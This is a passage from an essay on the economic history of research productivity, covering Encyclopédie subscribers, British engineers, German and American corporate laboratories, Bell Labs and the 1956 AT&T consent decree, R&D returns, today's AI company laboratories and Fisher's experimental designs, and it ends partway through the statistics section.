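A national series has no comparison group, so other researchers have compared places within one country. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert that described science and the crafts in detail. From a publisher's list of subscribers to the 1777–79 edition, they matched 7,081 French subscriptions to 193 cities, 85 of which had at least one subscriber. Among those 85, density ranged from 0.5 subscribers per thousand people in Strasbourg to 16.3 in Valence.

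Between 1750 and 1850, a French city in the top quarter of those with subscribers to the Encyclopédie grew about 35 percent more than a city with none, after adjustment for size, ports, early printing and the presence of a university. In 1700–50 the link was small and not statistically significant. Neither literacy nor general book-buying predicted city growth, so the result concerns a small group of people with technical interests. In a survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839–47, firms in areas with many subscribers were more productive in industries with a lot of recent invention, but not in older industries.

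Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat subscriptions as a sign of where educated and enterprising people already lived, not as the cause of growth. Cities with scientific societies before 1750 had almost four times as many subscribers per head as other cities, and they also grew faster after 1750. Wealth could explain both subscriptions and growth, since rich people could afford both encyclopaedias and factories. But the number of noble families, a rough measure of local wealth, was associated with faster growth only where there were also many subscribers. Migration makes it harder to draw conclusions about national growth, because cities in this period grew mainly by attracting migrants. If a scientific town drew workers and businesses from a neighbouring one, comparing cities would show a large effect even if France as a whole gained little.

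*Flow of Ideas* (Cinnirella, Hornung and Koschnick, 2025) traces all 3,300 members of Germany's active economic societies, which were founded in the late eighteenth century to collect and spread useful knowledge. Regions with more members had more patent holders and more exhibitors at world's fairs a century later. They also saw an immediate increase in manufacturing, opened vocational schools earlier and had more highly skilled mechanics by the middle of the nineteenth century. Regions whose members belonged to the same society later patented similar things, which fits the idea that the societies spread knowledge, since wealth alone would not lead two regions to the same technologies. But neighbouring regions often had similar industries as well as a society in common, and the societies may have recruited well in regions that were already about to industrialise.

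### The case against science

The economic historian Robert Allen explains the inventions of the Industrial Revolution by prices. As Bouscasse and colleagues summarise his argument, eighteenth-century Britain had high wages and cheap coal, so it was profitable to invent machines that saved labour or burned coal. The spinning jenny and the water frame saved labour, and the steam engine and the coke furnace burned coal. On this view, inventors elsewhere had less incentive to develop such machines. Prices can explain why people wanted these machines but not how they were able to build them, so Allen and Mokyr may both be partly right.

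Koschnick's results by industry fit a division of this kind. He found no significant link between science and innovation in patents for textiles, the industry that produced the spinning jenny and the water frame. The link was strong in engines, metalworking, mining, glass and pottery. Among the French cities, however, distance from a coalfield did not predict growth once Squicciarini and Voigtländer controlled for the subscribers and other differences. Coal was more expensive in France than in Britain, so this is weak evidence about Britain.

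Other historians, including Peter Mathias and Rupert Hall in the 1970s, doubt that science before 1800 was advanced enough to have much direct effect on industry. Koschnick's evidence partly supports them, because practical works that drew on science did worse than others until the 1720s. Even where science later helped, as with waterwheels, its predictions were often wrong, but engineers still gained from testing models and measuring their output. The doubters' argument is mostly about scientific theories, and a method of invention can be useful even when the theories that came with it are not.

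The economic historians Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda put more weight on craftsmen. In their view, the Scientific Revolution reached industry largely through practical mathematics and through precise measurement, which spread from the makers of scientific instruments to the makers of machines. Their work with Mokyr describes a Britain unusually rich in mechanics and toolmakers trained by apprenticeship. In the early nineteenth century, more than 10,000 English artisans worked in France, many of them teaching skills that no book contained. If such skills were what was scarce, the Royal Society's work could have had little effect in a country that lacked them.

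Koschnick's finding on measurement supports this view, as does the evidence that science gained most from the practical fields of instruments and navigation. But craftsmen and scientists are hard to separate. More than half of the 759 skilled British mechanics and engineers in Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample belonged to a scientific society or had published on their inventions. The share among all such mechanics and engineers was probably lower, because obscure ones left fewer records.

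### The long delay

English productivity accelerated about 150 years after the founding of the Royal Society and 190 years after Bacon's book. Even counting from 1740, when science and practice began to help each other in Koschnick's data, the delay was about 70 years.

Part of the delay arose because physics and astronomy advanced first, while chemistry, which dyers and potters needed, took longer to become reliable. Technical knowledge was also hard to get. Patents were public in principle, but until 1794 a reader had to know the patentee's name and find the document in one of three separate offices. Even after practical works began to benefit from science, the new designs had to spread through an economy in which most people still worked with older tools. This slow spread may explain much of the seventy years, because a better waterwheel has little effect on national productivity until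 many mills have copied it.

A delay this long also weakens the case for any particular cause. Printing, literacy, overseas trade and changes in land ownership all came before the acceleration too, and a theory that permits a lag of 150 years is hard to refute with dates. Mokyr's theory is less open to this objection than most, because he published his prediction of an eighteenth-century change more than twenty years before Koschnick tested it. But the prediction is broad, and it concerns the relationship between two kinds of knowledge. Turning that relationship into output required people who understood some of the science and could also build machines, and they were rare until engineering became a profession.

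## What changed when inventing became a profession?

In the mid-eighteenth century, most people who patented machines in Britain earned their living from something else. Hanlon describes them as mainly manufacturers, such as textile makers who patented textile machines. Some gentlemen also invented as a pastime. From about the 1770s, a growing number of people specialised in invention and design and called themselves engineers. They sold or licensed their patents, took consulting work, or went into partnership with a business owner, as the steam-engine inventor James Watt did with Matthew Boulton.

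Watt thought an engineer needed drawing, geometry, algebra, arithmetic and the elements of mechanics. In 1818, at the first meeting of what became the Institution of Civil Engineers, Henry Palmer called the engineer a mediator between the philosopher and the working mechanic. Few of these people had much formal education. Most had served an apprenticeship, often with a carpenter or joiner, and taught themselves the theory.

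### British engineers after 1760

Hanlon collected the occupations that inventors gave on British patents from 1700 onwards. He matched by hand the patents that belonged to the same person, which gave him 8,328 inventors up to 1849. Engineers appeared on about 10 percent of patents in 1800–10, 20 percent in the 1840s and just under 30 percent in the 1860s. They also patented more per person than any other group, and in more of the Patent Office's 147 categories of technology.

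| Occupation, 1700–1849 | Patents per inventor | Categories per inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 2.07 | 2.46 |
| Esquires | 1.73 | 1.90 |
| Chemical manufacturers | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| Gentry | 1.57 | 1.82 |
| Machinery and tool makers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Textile manufacturers | 1.46 | 1.39 |

A single engineer's patent did not usually cover more categories than anyone else's. Engineers ranged more widely because they patented more often.

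Engineers' patents also seem to have been better. From 1852 an owner had to pay £50 after three years and £100 after seven to keep a patent in force, when a full-time worker earned about £33 a year. Owners paid the first fee on only 18 percent of patents. Patents with an engineer among the inventors were 4.6 percentage points more likely than others to be kept in force at that point, while manufacturers' patents were only 1.4 points more likely. Engineers were also more likely to show a patented invention at the Great Exhibition of 1851. The evidence from references in print is mixed. Engineers' patents score well on an index that includes modern histories, but their lead is too small to distinguish from chance on one that uses only publications of the time. Historians' interest in famous engineers may explain the difference.

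None of this evidence directly shows that engineers invented more per hour. They held about 36 percent more patents than the sample average of 1.52. If they also spent 50 percent more time inventing, which is likely for people who did it for a living, they produced fewer patents per hour than the average inventor, though probably better ones. In the idea production function, the new profession almost certainly raised research effort, *S*, but its effect on θ, the productivity of that effort, is much less clear.

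Hanlon's most informative test follows individual inventors over time. Joseph Bramah described himself in his patents as a cabinet maker from 1778, then as an engine maker, and first as an engineer in 1795, when he patented his hydraulic press. He took out eleven more patents after that, including ones for a beer engine, a machine for numbering banknotes and a fountain pen. The sample has 380 inventors with several patents who called themselves engineers at least once. After first using the title, they took out about 0.25 more patents a year, against a sample average of 0.32. Part of that rise is automatic, because an inventor can only appear as an engineer by taking out a patent. Excluding the first year as an engineer, the rise is 0.07, and Hanlon expects the true figure to lie between the two. They also worked with partners more often after the change.

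Comparing each person's output before and after a change of title removes differences in lasting talent, but people chose when to change their title. In a discussion of Hanlon's paper, Vicky Fouka asked whether "engineer" was a catch-all name for any productive inventor of the time, and whether the label came after the rise in output. Bramah had taken out six patents before he called himself an engineer. A man whose early inventions had made money could afford both to call himself an engineer and to invent more.

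This objection applies less to large construction projects, because historical records show who was in charge and what they had done before. Parliament gave Westminster Bridge, the most expensive British infrastructure project of the early eighteenth century, to Charles Labelye, who had never worked on a major project. About 75 percent of major projects between 1600 and 1760 had a chief engineer who had not run one before, compared with about 35 percent from 1760 to 1830. The busiest chief engineers of 1700–50 ran four major projects each, while John Smeaton ran eighteen in the next fifty years and trained five people who went on to run their own. Experience now passed from one project to the next, which is a plausible way for a profession to make design work more productive. But Hanlon does not measure whether the later bridges and docks were better or cheaper as a result.

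In France, too, engineers patented more than other inventors, in more fields, and applied for longer protection. But their share of French patents stayed roughly level from 1791 to 1843. Hanlon points out that the French state trained its engineers mainly for public works, especially military ones. Since engineers outperformed other inventors in both countries, Britain stood out for the number of people who became engineers. It is harder to show that this led to more invention in Britain. Hanlon's data include 11,804 French patents from 1791 to 1843 and 11,243 British ones from 1700 to 1849, but the totals aren't comparable. The French figure includes technologies copied from abroad, the British one leaves out inventions communicated from abroad, and British patents were expensive before 1852.

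### Why the growth model produces a take-off

Hanlon's 2022 working paper also offers a theory of how engineers could have started modern growth. In the model, skilled workers sometimes discover new ideas by accident at work. A person can instead become an engineer, who finds ideas at a higher rate but must pay a fixed cost to do research. Both kinds of discovery become easier in proportion to the existing stock of technology.

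In Hanlon's account, when technology is primitive, engineers would discover too little to cover their fixed costs, so nobody becomes one. Accidental discoveries slowly improve technology until engineering pays better than other work. Some people then become engineers, and growth speeds up. This never happens if inventors can't profit from their ideas or if skills are too expensive to acquire. Hanlon can therefore combine it with older accounts that stress property rights or Britain's supply of trained craftsmen.

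The growth rate in the model simplifies to

growth = *g* + *E* (*h* − *g*)

where *g* is growth from accidental discoveries alone, *E* is the share of people who are engineers, and *h* is the rate at which technology would grow if everybody were one. Suppose *g* is 0.2 percent a year and *h* is 30 percent. If 1 percent of people become engineers, growth rises to 0.5 percent and stays there. Those two growth rates are the ones Bouscasse and colleagues prefer for English productivity before and after 1810.

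The rise is permanent only because Hanlon follows Romer in setting φ to 1. If φ is instead −2.1, as in the earlier worked example, and research effort keeps growing just fast enough to have sustained the old rate, growth still jumps from 0.2 to 0.5 percent but then falls to 0.34 percent after sixty years and 0.30 percent after a century, on its way back to 0.2. Wages in the model rise in proportion to technology, and with φ below 1 engineers' earnings would rise more slowly than wages, so people would eventually leave the profession unless the market for new machines kept growing.

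British growth did not fade in this way, but that doesn't show which assumption is right. Engineers' share of patents roughly tripled between the 1800s and the 1860s, and the total number of patents also rose, so research effort was probably growing much faster than before. That would have kept growth up under either assumption. The abstract of the 2025 *Economic Journal* version covers Hanlon's evidence on engineers but not the growth theory.

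### From Giessen to General Electric

While British engineers worked for themselves or in small firms, German chemists were developing a different way to organise research. In the 1820s Justus von Liebig opened a chemical laboratory in Giessen, where students learned the experimental method by watching and doing research. Scientists came from abroad to study its layout. University laboratories like this trained chemists as well as producing research, and by the 1870s and 1880s German dye makers such as BASF and Hoechst had their own research laboratories.

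*Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024), drawing on historians of the dye industry, describes Bayer in 1891. The company had a central laboratory with the latest instruments, a library of scientific literature and patents, and a seminar room. Around the central laboratory were specialised laboratories where scientists with doctorates worked on applications. The dye firms also paid for university research and worked with professors and their graduate students. A chemist at such a firm could find out what others had already tried, test an idea with good equipment, and pass a promising result to colleagues who knew what the product had to do.

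Thomas Edison's workshop at Menlo Park in New Jersey employed people to invent and produced many patents, but Edison controlled it himself, and it was not a department of a manufacturing company. The research laboratory that General Electric set up in 1900 had no direct connection to Edison's. Many American inventors of the time sold their patents instead of manufacturing, and lawyers, brokers and specialist journals helped companies find inventions worth buying. In 1885 the head of the patent department at American Bell, the telephone company, advised his managers that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors".

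Several changes made this advice out of date. Mergers created very large companies around 1900, and an improvement is worth more to a company with more output. Saving a cent a pound is worth $1,000 a year to a firm that makes 100,000 pounds a year and $1 million to one that makes 100 million. Schools and colleges also produced more people who could staff a laboratory. About 6 percent of Americans finished secondary school in 1900 and 30 percent in 1930. When the British blockade in the First World War cut off German dyes and chemicals, American companies discovered how much they relied on German laboratories, and many opened their own after the war. Mergers and the expansion of schooling had been under way for decades by then, so Hartog and colleagues tentatively suggest that a change in attitudes to science was the trigger.

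### The American shift of the 1920s

Hartog and colleagues digitised the records of about 1.6 million American patents granted since 1856 to trace how industrial laboratories changed invention. They linked inventors to census returns for their ages and occupations, and linked the companies that owned the patents to surveys of industrial laboratories that the National Research Council began in 1920. The surveys covered only companies with a separate laboratory that had permanent staff and equipment.

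Engineers began to take over American invention in the 1920s, a century after they became important in Britain. By the 1940s they accounted for a quarter of patents but only 0.7 percent of the labour force. Hartog and colleagues found the same result when they added the occupations engineers usually came from, to check whether people had started calling themselves engineers without changing what they did. By 1940, 40 percent of engineers' patents belonged to companies with laboratories.

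The share of patents with more than one inventor was flat or falling until about 1920, then rose abruptly. Nearly all the rise came from companies, especially those with laboratories, while inventors who kept their own patents worked in teams about as often as before. In the nineteenth century, partners were often relatives, and a typical pair was a machinist and a factory operative. Between 1920 and 1945, typical pairs included a mechanical and an electrical engineer, or a chemist and a chemical engineer. Pairs in companies were almost twice as likely as other pairs to patent together again within a decade.

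Inventors also took longer to reach their peak. Those born after 1880 began their careers with fewer and older technologies than their elders were using, but overtook them in their thirties. The share of patents that cited academic papers rose from under 0.1 percent in the nineteenth century to over 2 percent in the 1940s. The new system was also harder for women to enter. In the 1940s, their share of laboratory inventors was about a seventh of their share of independent inventors, which was itself tiny.

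Hartog and colleagues measured a patent's novelty by the technology classes the Patent Office had assigned to it. There are 474 broad classes, and a patent counts as radically novel if no earlier patent has the same combination. The share of such patents fell until about 1920 and then rose quickly until 1950, in every broad area of technology. It averaged 5.4 percent over the period to 1945. Teams in companies with laboratories were 3.3 percentage points more likely to produce a radically novel patent than lone inventors who were not engineers and owned their own patents. Independent teams did no better than those lone inventors.

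Even if every patent had moved from a lone inventor to a laboratory team, the share of novel patents would have risen by only 3.3 points. The actual contribution was smaller because many inventors still worked alone. The novelty measure also favours patents with many classes, since a set of five is less likely to have appeared before than a set of two. The number of classes per patent rose steadily over these decades, which would raise measured novelty but can't explain a sudden turn in 1920.

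The journal *Research Policy* has since published the study. The working paper's abstract said that the new system overtook craftsmanship within twenty years of 1920. The published abstract says only that the new system started to replace the old one rapidly in the early 1920s.

### Did the laboratories cause the change?

Hartog and colleagues write that their study "can only hint at causal relations". Its clearest gap is that they did not link all of each inventor's patents, so they can't compare the same person before and after joining a laboratory, as Hanlon did with people who became engineers. Companies may have hired teams that were already inventive. They may also have opened laboratories in fields such as chemistry and electronics, where new combinations were easier to find. Allowing for differences between fields over time removes about a third of the teams' advantage.

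The first laboratory survey appeared in 1920, exactly when the change began, so the data on earlier laboratories are much weaker. This gap can't explain the rise of engineers or teams, which Hartog and colleagues measured from census returns and patents alone, but it makes it harder to tell whether laboratories came first.

Some of the evidence suggests that organisation itself mattered. Independent teams did not become more common or more novel, although both should have happened if better-educated inventors explained the whole change. Company teams had about the same advantage in novelty before 1920 as after it, so the overall rise came largely from more inventors working in companies. This pattern would be expected if laboratories help specialists combine what they know, but also if talented people increasingly preferred a salary.

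The link to economic growth is weaker still. Hartog and colleagues cite a conjecture by the economist Ashish Arora and co-authors that the rise and fall of corporate laboratories partly explains why American labour productivity grew faster between 1920 and 1970 and more slowly afterwards. The timing fits, but the same decades brought electric factories, motor transport and far more schooling, and we can't observe how the United States would have grown without the laboratories. American income per person had also been growing at about its long-run rate since 1870, half a century before engineers and laboratories became important there. The United States could import British and German technology, so it evidently did not need its own professional inventors to grow quickly, at least for a time.

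### After 1945

Companies lost their lead in novelty after the Second World War. The share of patents that combined broad classes in new ways began to fall in the 1950s, while new combinations of much finer categories, which usually mark smaller steps, kept becoming more common until at least the 1980s. Company teams' advantage over lone inventors shrank, and by the last quarter of the twentieth century they were less likely than independent teams to produce a radically novel patent.

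One explanation is that inventors had already tried the easier combinations. The 474 broad classes make only 112,101 possible pairs, and each new patent leaves fewer untried. But that should have affected independent inventors too, so it does not explain why companies fell behind them. Hartog and colleagues suggest that teams became too large to coordinate, because the number of working relationships rises from three in a team of three to 45 in a team of ten. Companies may also have decided that small improvements to existing products paid better.

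The data can't separate these explanations. Hartog and colleagues could not identify laboratories after 1945, so for the post-war years they counted the research staff of AT&T's Bell Labs in the same group as two employees of a small manufacturer.

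## What did the large corporate laboratory yield?

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, set up Bell Labs in 1925 to do its research. By 1950 the laboratory had 6,000 employees, about a third of them scientists and engineers. According to Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, these made up 1 percent of all scientists and engineers in the United States. Four members of the 1950 staff later won Nobel Prizes in physics. Bell's researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and the silicon solar cell in 1954, and one of them, Claude Shannon, founded information theory in 1948.

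Bell developed the transistor to replace the vacuum tubes that amplified long-distance telephone calls, because the tubes burned out and wasted power. Its managers wanted a solid device and put together a group to study semiconductors, materials such as germanium that conduct electricity only moderately well. The group included John Bardeen, a theorist, and Walter Brattain, an experimenter. They could call on chemists and metallurgists who knew how to purify germanium, and other engineers in the company then worked out how to manufacture the device. A university physics department could have hired Bardeen, but it probably could not have hired all the other specialists.

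AT&T could afford this because it had almost no competitors. It controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of the local ones, and its telephone companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Regulators limited its profits to a set return on the money it had invested, so cutting research would have done little for shareholders. AT&T's revenue more than tripled between 1950 and 1965, and the laboratory's staff grew to 15,000.

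In 1925 nobody knew which sciences would matter for telephones, so Harold Arnold, the first head of research at Bell Labs, included metallurgy, acoustics, physiology and psychology. AT&T had so many activities that it could hope to find a use for whatever turned up, but often it found none. A federal inquiry in 1934 found that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them.

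DuPont, the chemical company, worked in a similar way. In 1927 it began funding fundamental research, and the next year it hired the chemist Wallace Carothers from Harvard to study how small molecules join into long chains. DuPont already made rayon, film and paint, so it could expect to use the findings. Carothers's group made nylon in 1935. Other chemists at the company then had to find a cheap way to make the ingredients, and its engineers had to learn to spin fibre from a molten plastic. Nylon stockings went on sale across the country in 1940.

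DuPont spent the decades after the Second World War looking for another product as successful as nylon. In their history of its research, David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith describe growing budgets and few products of comparable value. One disappointment was Corfam, an artificial leather that DuPont began selling in the 1960s and withdrew in 1971 after heavy losses. Lists of a laboratory's famous inventions tend to leave out projects like Corfam, so they are a poor guide to whether the research was profitable.

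### The 1956 consent decree

In January 1949 the US government sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment and asked the court to split off Western Electric. The Department of Defense opposed the split because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both parties accept. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license all its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3 percent of all American patents in force.

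About 58 percent of these patents had their main use outside telecommunications, in industries where AT&T did not compete. The decree covered them only because AT&T owned them, not because anyone had judged them promising, so they are a good test of how much others could do with a large laboratory's work once it was free.

Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' patents cited AT&T's, since inventors had to cite the patents they built on even when the licence was free. They matched 4,533 AT&T patents with 70,180 patents by other owners from the same year and technical class, with the same number of earlier citations. They used only AT&T patents from before 1949, so that the lawsuit could not have influenced what the company patented. From 1949 to 1954 the two groups were cited at almost the same rate. In 1955, when AT&T and some other companies could already expect free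 licensing, AT&T's patents began to be cited more often. The gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

| Who cited AT&T's patents | Change per patent per year, 1955–60 | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|
| All other companies and inventors | +0.020 | +17% |
| Young and small companies and individual inventors | +0.014 | +32% |
| All other outsiders | +0.006 | +6% |
| AT&T itself | −0.006 | about −32% |

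The last percentage comes from applying the paper's method to its published coefficients. AT&T built much less on its own patents after the decree, but it had cited them so little before that the total number of citations still rose. That net increase is barely statistically significant.

A general surge of interest in AT&T's fields would have produced the same pattern, so the economists looked at four large companies that the decree did not affect because they already had agreements to use the patents. These companies made 12 percent of all citations to AT&T's patents, and they did not cite them more after the decree.

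The extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $6 million for each extra citation. This is an upper limit because it assumes that none of the citing inventions would have existed without the decree. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports $5.8 billion for the published version of the study and dates the divergence from 1956 instead of 1955.

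Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) confirm in the published version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, that the increase in innovation was lasting but occurred only outside telecommunications, the industry that the government had sued over. AT&T's telephone companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made, so a rival with free access to the technology still had nobody to sell to.

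Before the decree, AT&T charged royalties of only 1 to 6 percent of the sales price, but small companies also had to negotiate with a much larger one. The 32 percent rise suggests that this arrangement had kept many of them out. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, credited the lawsuit with getting the independent semiconductor industry started. Bell Labs researchers such as William Shockley left to start or join new companies, and AT&T's liberal licensing let those companies use the laboratory's research. Most of the measured increase came from newcomers, so part of it was probably due to more research effort rather than more discovery per researcher.

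The working paper also compares whole fields. In the first five years, patenting grew 25 percent more in fields with freed patents than in similar fields without them. I trust this figure less than the patent-by-patent comparison because the fields probably differed in promise. AT&T held many patents in electronics just before that industry took off.

AT&T did not shrink its laboratory in response to the decree. It kept spending about the same share of its revenue on research, and its patenting grew only slightly more slowly than that of established companies in the same fields. But AT&T earned its profits from regulated telephone service, and a company that depended on income from its patents would have had much more reason to cut back.

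### Returns to company research

Few companies resembled AT&T. Griliches (1998), in his introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, reviews three decades of work on what ordinary manufacturers earned from research and development (R&D). The usual method treats a firm's accumulated research spending as a kind of capital and estimates how much more firms with more of it produce from the same labour and machinery. Between 1957 and 1965, across 883 American manufacturers, 1 percent more research capital went with about 0.07 percent more output. The figure was about 0.1 percent in research-heavy industries such as chemicals and 0.05 percent elsewhere.

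Griliches's overall estimate of the return was 27 percent a year. For example, if a firm produces $100 of output a year and has $26 of research capital, adding 1 percent to that capital, or 26 cents, raises output by 7 cents a year, about 27 percent of the amount added. This is a gross return, which doesn't subtract the value research loses as it goes out of date. If research loses 15 percent of its value each year, as economists often assume, the net return is 12 percent.

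Later estimates were similar. A study of 924 business units in the 1970s gave a return of about 18 percent, and a study of 193 manufacturing industries from 1959 to 1978 gave about 30 percent. Basic research appeared to matter more for productivity than other R&D, which partly supports the way Bell Labs worked, although companies that could afford basic research may also have been better run.

Griliches called the credibility of findings that research raises productivity "shaky". They depend on the assumption that the research came first, but a thriving firm can also afford more research. He wanted natural experiments, such as unexpected tax credits that helped some firms more than others.

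Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen later used changes in American federal and state tax credits in this way, for firms between 1981 and 2001. They also estimated how one firm's research affects others. Firms with similar technology, identified from patents, gain ideas from it, while firms that sell similar products, identified from sales, lose customers. They estimated a private return of about 21 percent a year and a social return of about 55 percent. Smaller firms' research had a lower social return because they tended to work in technical niches where few others could use the results.

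### Why companies withdrew from science

In the 1960s DuPont's central laboratory published more articles in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* than MIT and Caltech combined. DuPont closed it in 2016. By then many other large companies had also withdrawn from science, though they still spent money on R&D. *The changing structure of American innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2020) reviews a century of American innovation and describes a growing division of labour in which universities do the research and large companies do the development. Between 1985 and 2015 the share of research in American business R&D fell from about 30 percent to under 20 percent.

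Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi had earlier counted the scientific papers that company employees published between 1980 and the mid-2000s, and found a decline in a range of industries. They also compared companies' stock-market values with their accumulated papers and patents. Investors valued patents about as highly as before, but valued companies' own science less. Companies may have published less because they became more secretive, but the economists doubt that this was the main reason.

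Rivals' use of a company's discoveries is one possible cause of the decline in corporate research. Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer studied about 800,000 company papers from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when their own patents drew on it and less when their rivals' patents did. This is good evidence that spillovers to rivals discourage research. But they would explain a decline over time only if rivals also became quicker to use each other's science, or companies became more worried about it.

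Companies also now operate in fewer lines of business. AT&T could risk money on basic research partly because it worked in so many fields, and a company with three products has fewer uses for an unexpected discovery. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that companies' withdrawal from research was associated with a narrower range of business and with foreign competition. The withdrawal could instead have led to the narrowing, since a company that has closed its laboratory has less reason to enter new fields.

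The best-designed study, by Arora, Belenzon and several co-authors, measured how university research affected companies' own research. It used changes in federal research budgets that depended on which politicians sat on the relevant committees of Congress, and so had little to do with any company's plans. University inventions reduced companies' research, apparently because start-ups brought those inventions to market, so universities partly replaced the corporate laboratory. But universities also trained the laboratory's staff, and new PhD graduates increased companies' research. Published knowledge by itself made little difference.

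Antitrust policy could have either encouraged or discouraged corporate research. After the war DuPont's managers expected the authorities to block large acquisitions, so they tried to grow through their own research. When enforcement loosened in the 1980s, buying a small company with a promising product became a substitute for in-house research. The evidence for this is mostly timing and the records of a few companies.

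Others blame antitrust for the decline of Bell Labs, because the government broke up AT&T in 1984 and ended the monopoly that had paid for the laboratory. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later found that AT&T's successor companies patented less after the break-up, but telecommunications patenting by American inventors as a whole rose by about a fifth. The break-up may have damaged the laboratory while helping invention in its industry.

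### Laboratories and American productivity growth

Arora and his co-authors conjecture that corporate laboratories account for part of the rise and fall in American productivity growth. The economist Robert Gordon estimates that output per hour grew 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014, a rise of one percentage point followed by a fall of 1.2 points.

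Multiplying the share of national income that companies spent on research by the return to society on that research gives a rough estimate of how much it added to growth. American industry spent $234 million on research in 1940, according to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the president. That was about 0.23 percent of national income, which at a return of 55 percent a year would add 0.13 percentage points to growth. By the mid-1960s companies were spending about 0.9 percent of national income from their own funds, which would add 0.5 points. Averaged over the fifty years, company research might explain about a quarter of the acceleration.

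The theory fits the years after 1970 less well. Companies' own R&D spending kept rising and reached about 1.8 percent of national income by 2000. At the same return, that spending would have added a full percentage point to growth, yet productivity grew more slowly than before. The laboratories can explain this only if the returns to R&D fell or the shift from research to development slowed productivity growth.

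Griliches found no fall in the returns to R&D during the 1970s, when the productivity slowdown had already begun, and he judged the measured effects of R&D too small to explain it. The shift from research to development involved ten percentage points of an R&D budget worth 1.8 percent of national income, or only about 0.2 percent of national income. Even if that money would have earned an extra 100 percent a year in research, growth would have been only 0.2 points faster. Productivity growth also slowed around 1973, before companies began to publish less.

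These calculations use average returns, which could badly understate the returns from a laboratory that produced the transistor. Many of the transistor's benefits arrived slowly and in services such as health and finance, where, as Griliches pointed out, economists have almost no decent measures of output. The calculations are therefore a better guide to ordinary company research than to Bell Labs.

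Electrification explains at least some of the early growth. Factories replaced the central steam engine and its belts with a separate electric motor on each machine, so managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David attributed about half of the acceleration in American factory productivity in the 1920s to this change. Companies with laboratories made many of the motors, but the electric motor was invented before the laboratories existed.

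Schooling probably explains little of why growth was faster between 1920 and 1970. In Gordon's accounts, it contributed roughly the same amount to growth before, during and after those decades. It may still have mattered indirectly, by supplying laboratory staff.

The yield of company laboratories after 1945 is hard to separate from the effects of wartime research, because some of it was a return on public spending. Bell Labs worked on around a thousand military projects during the Second World War, so government money paid for part of what it knew in 1950. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that places that received more wartime research contracts later patented more and had more high-technology jobs, at least until the 1970s.

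### The AI companies' laboratories

The laboratories of Google, OpenAI and other AI companies have again made industry the leader in a field of research. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023, although universities still produced more of the most highly cited papers. Like Bell Labs, these laboratories employ scientists and engineers together and draw many of their problems from the business. Google's advertising income has paid for long projects, much as telephone bills did at Bell Labs. One was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two Google DeepMind researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

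But this revival covers much less of science than the old laboratories did, since most of it is in computing, and it may not last. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build the products that became Google's strongest competition. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer found that this kind of spillover discourages company research. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the size, design and training data of GPT-4, partly for competitive reasons. Such secrecy may make companies more willing to fund research, but it leaves outsiders less to build on.

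## Did statistics make research more productive?

Statistics changed how much a researcher could learn from an experiment of a given size, whereas engineers and company laboratories changed who did research and how researchers worked together. Many of the statistical methods come from Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London. In 1919 it hired the mathematician Ronald Fisher to find out whether more could be learned from its old crop records.

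Differences in soil within a field can hide a fertiliser's effect or be mistaken for it. In a barley experiment that Rothamsted began in 1852, each form of nitrogen fertiliser had its own strip of land. All four plots with rape cake, the residue from pressing rapeseed for oil, did better than all four plots without nitrogen. The statistician Yates (1935) pointed out in *Complex Experiments* that a gradual change in the soil from one end of the field to the other could have produced the same result.

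Fisher dealt with this problem by combining several techniques. In replication, the experimenter gives each treatment several plots and uses the differences between plots with the same treatment to estimate how much soil alone can distort a comparison. In blocking, the experimenter divides the land into compact blocks, grows every treatment once in each, and compares treatments only within blocks, so that good soil in one block helps all of them equally. A Latin square blocks in two directions. For example, five treatments can share a grid of five rows and five columns, with each treatment appearing once in every row and column.

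Randomisation means drawing lots for the position of each treatment within its block. Good soil can then favour a treatment only by luck, and the experimenter can calculate how often luck would produce a difference of a given size. *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments in agronomy* (Piepho et al., 2026) reports a test of this claim on wheat yields, published in 1911, from a field where every plot was treated identically. Piepho and his co-authors simulated experiments by assigning five imaginary treatments to the plots, so any treatment effect they found had to be false. False effects appeared about as often as the theory predicts when the layouts were random, but the estimated error was wrong when the treatments repeated in a fixed order.

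### Three fertilisers on eight plots

In 1926 Rothamsted's director, John Russell, advised experimenters to ask only one question at a time. Fisher disagreed in print the same year and recommended what he later called factorial designs, in which the experimenter tests every combination of several factors at once.

Three fertilisers, each either present or absent, make eight combinations. With *n*, *p* and *k* for the yields of plots given nitrogen, phosphate and potash, and *o* for the plot given nothing, the effect of nitrogen is

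¼ [(*n* − *o*) + (*np* − *p*) + (*nk* − *k*) + (*npk* − *pk*)]

The estimated effect of nitrogen is the average yield of the four plots with nitrogen minus the average yield of the four without. If each plot's yield has an error variance of σ², the variance of the estimate is σ²/4 + σ²/4, or σ²/2. The same eight plots also give the effects of phosphate and potash with the same precision.

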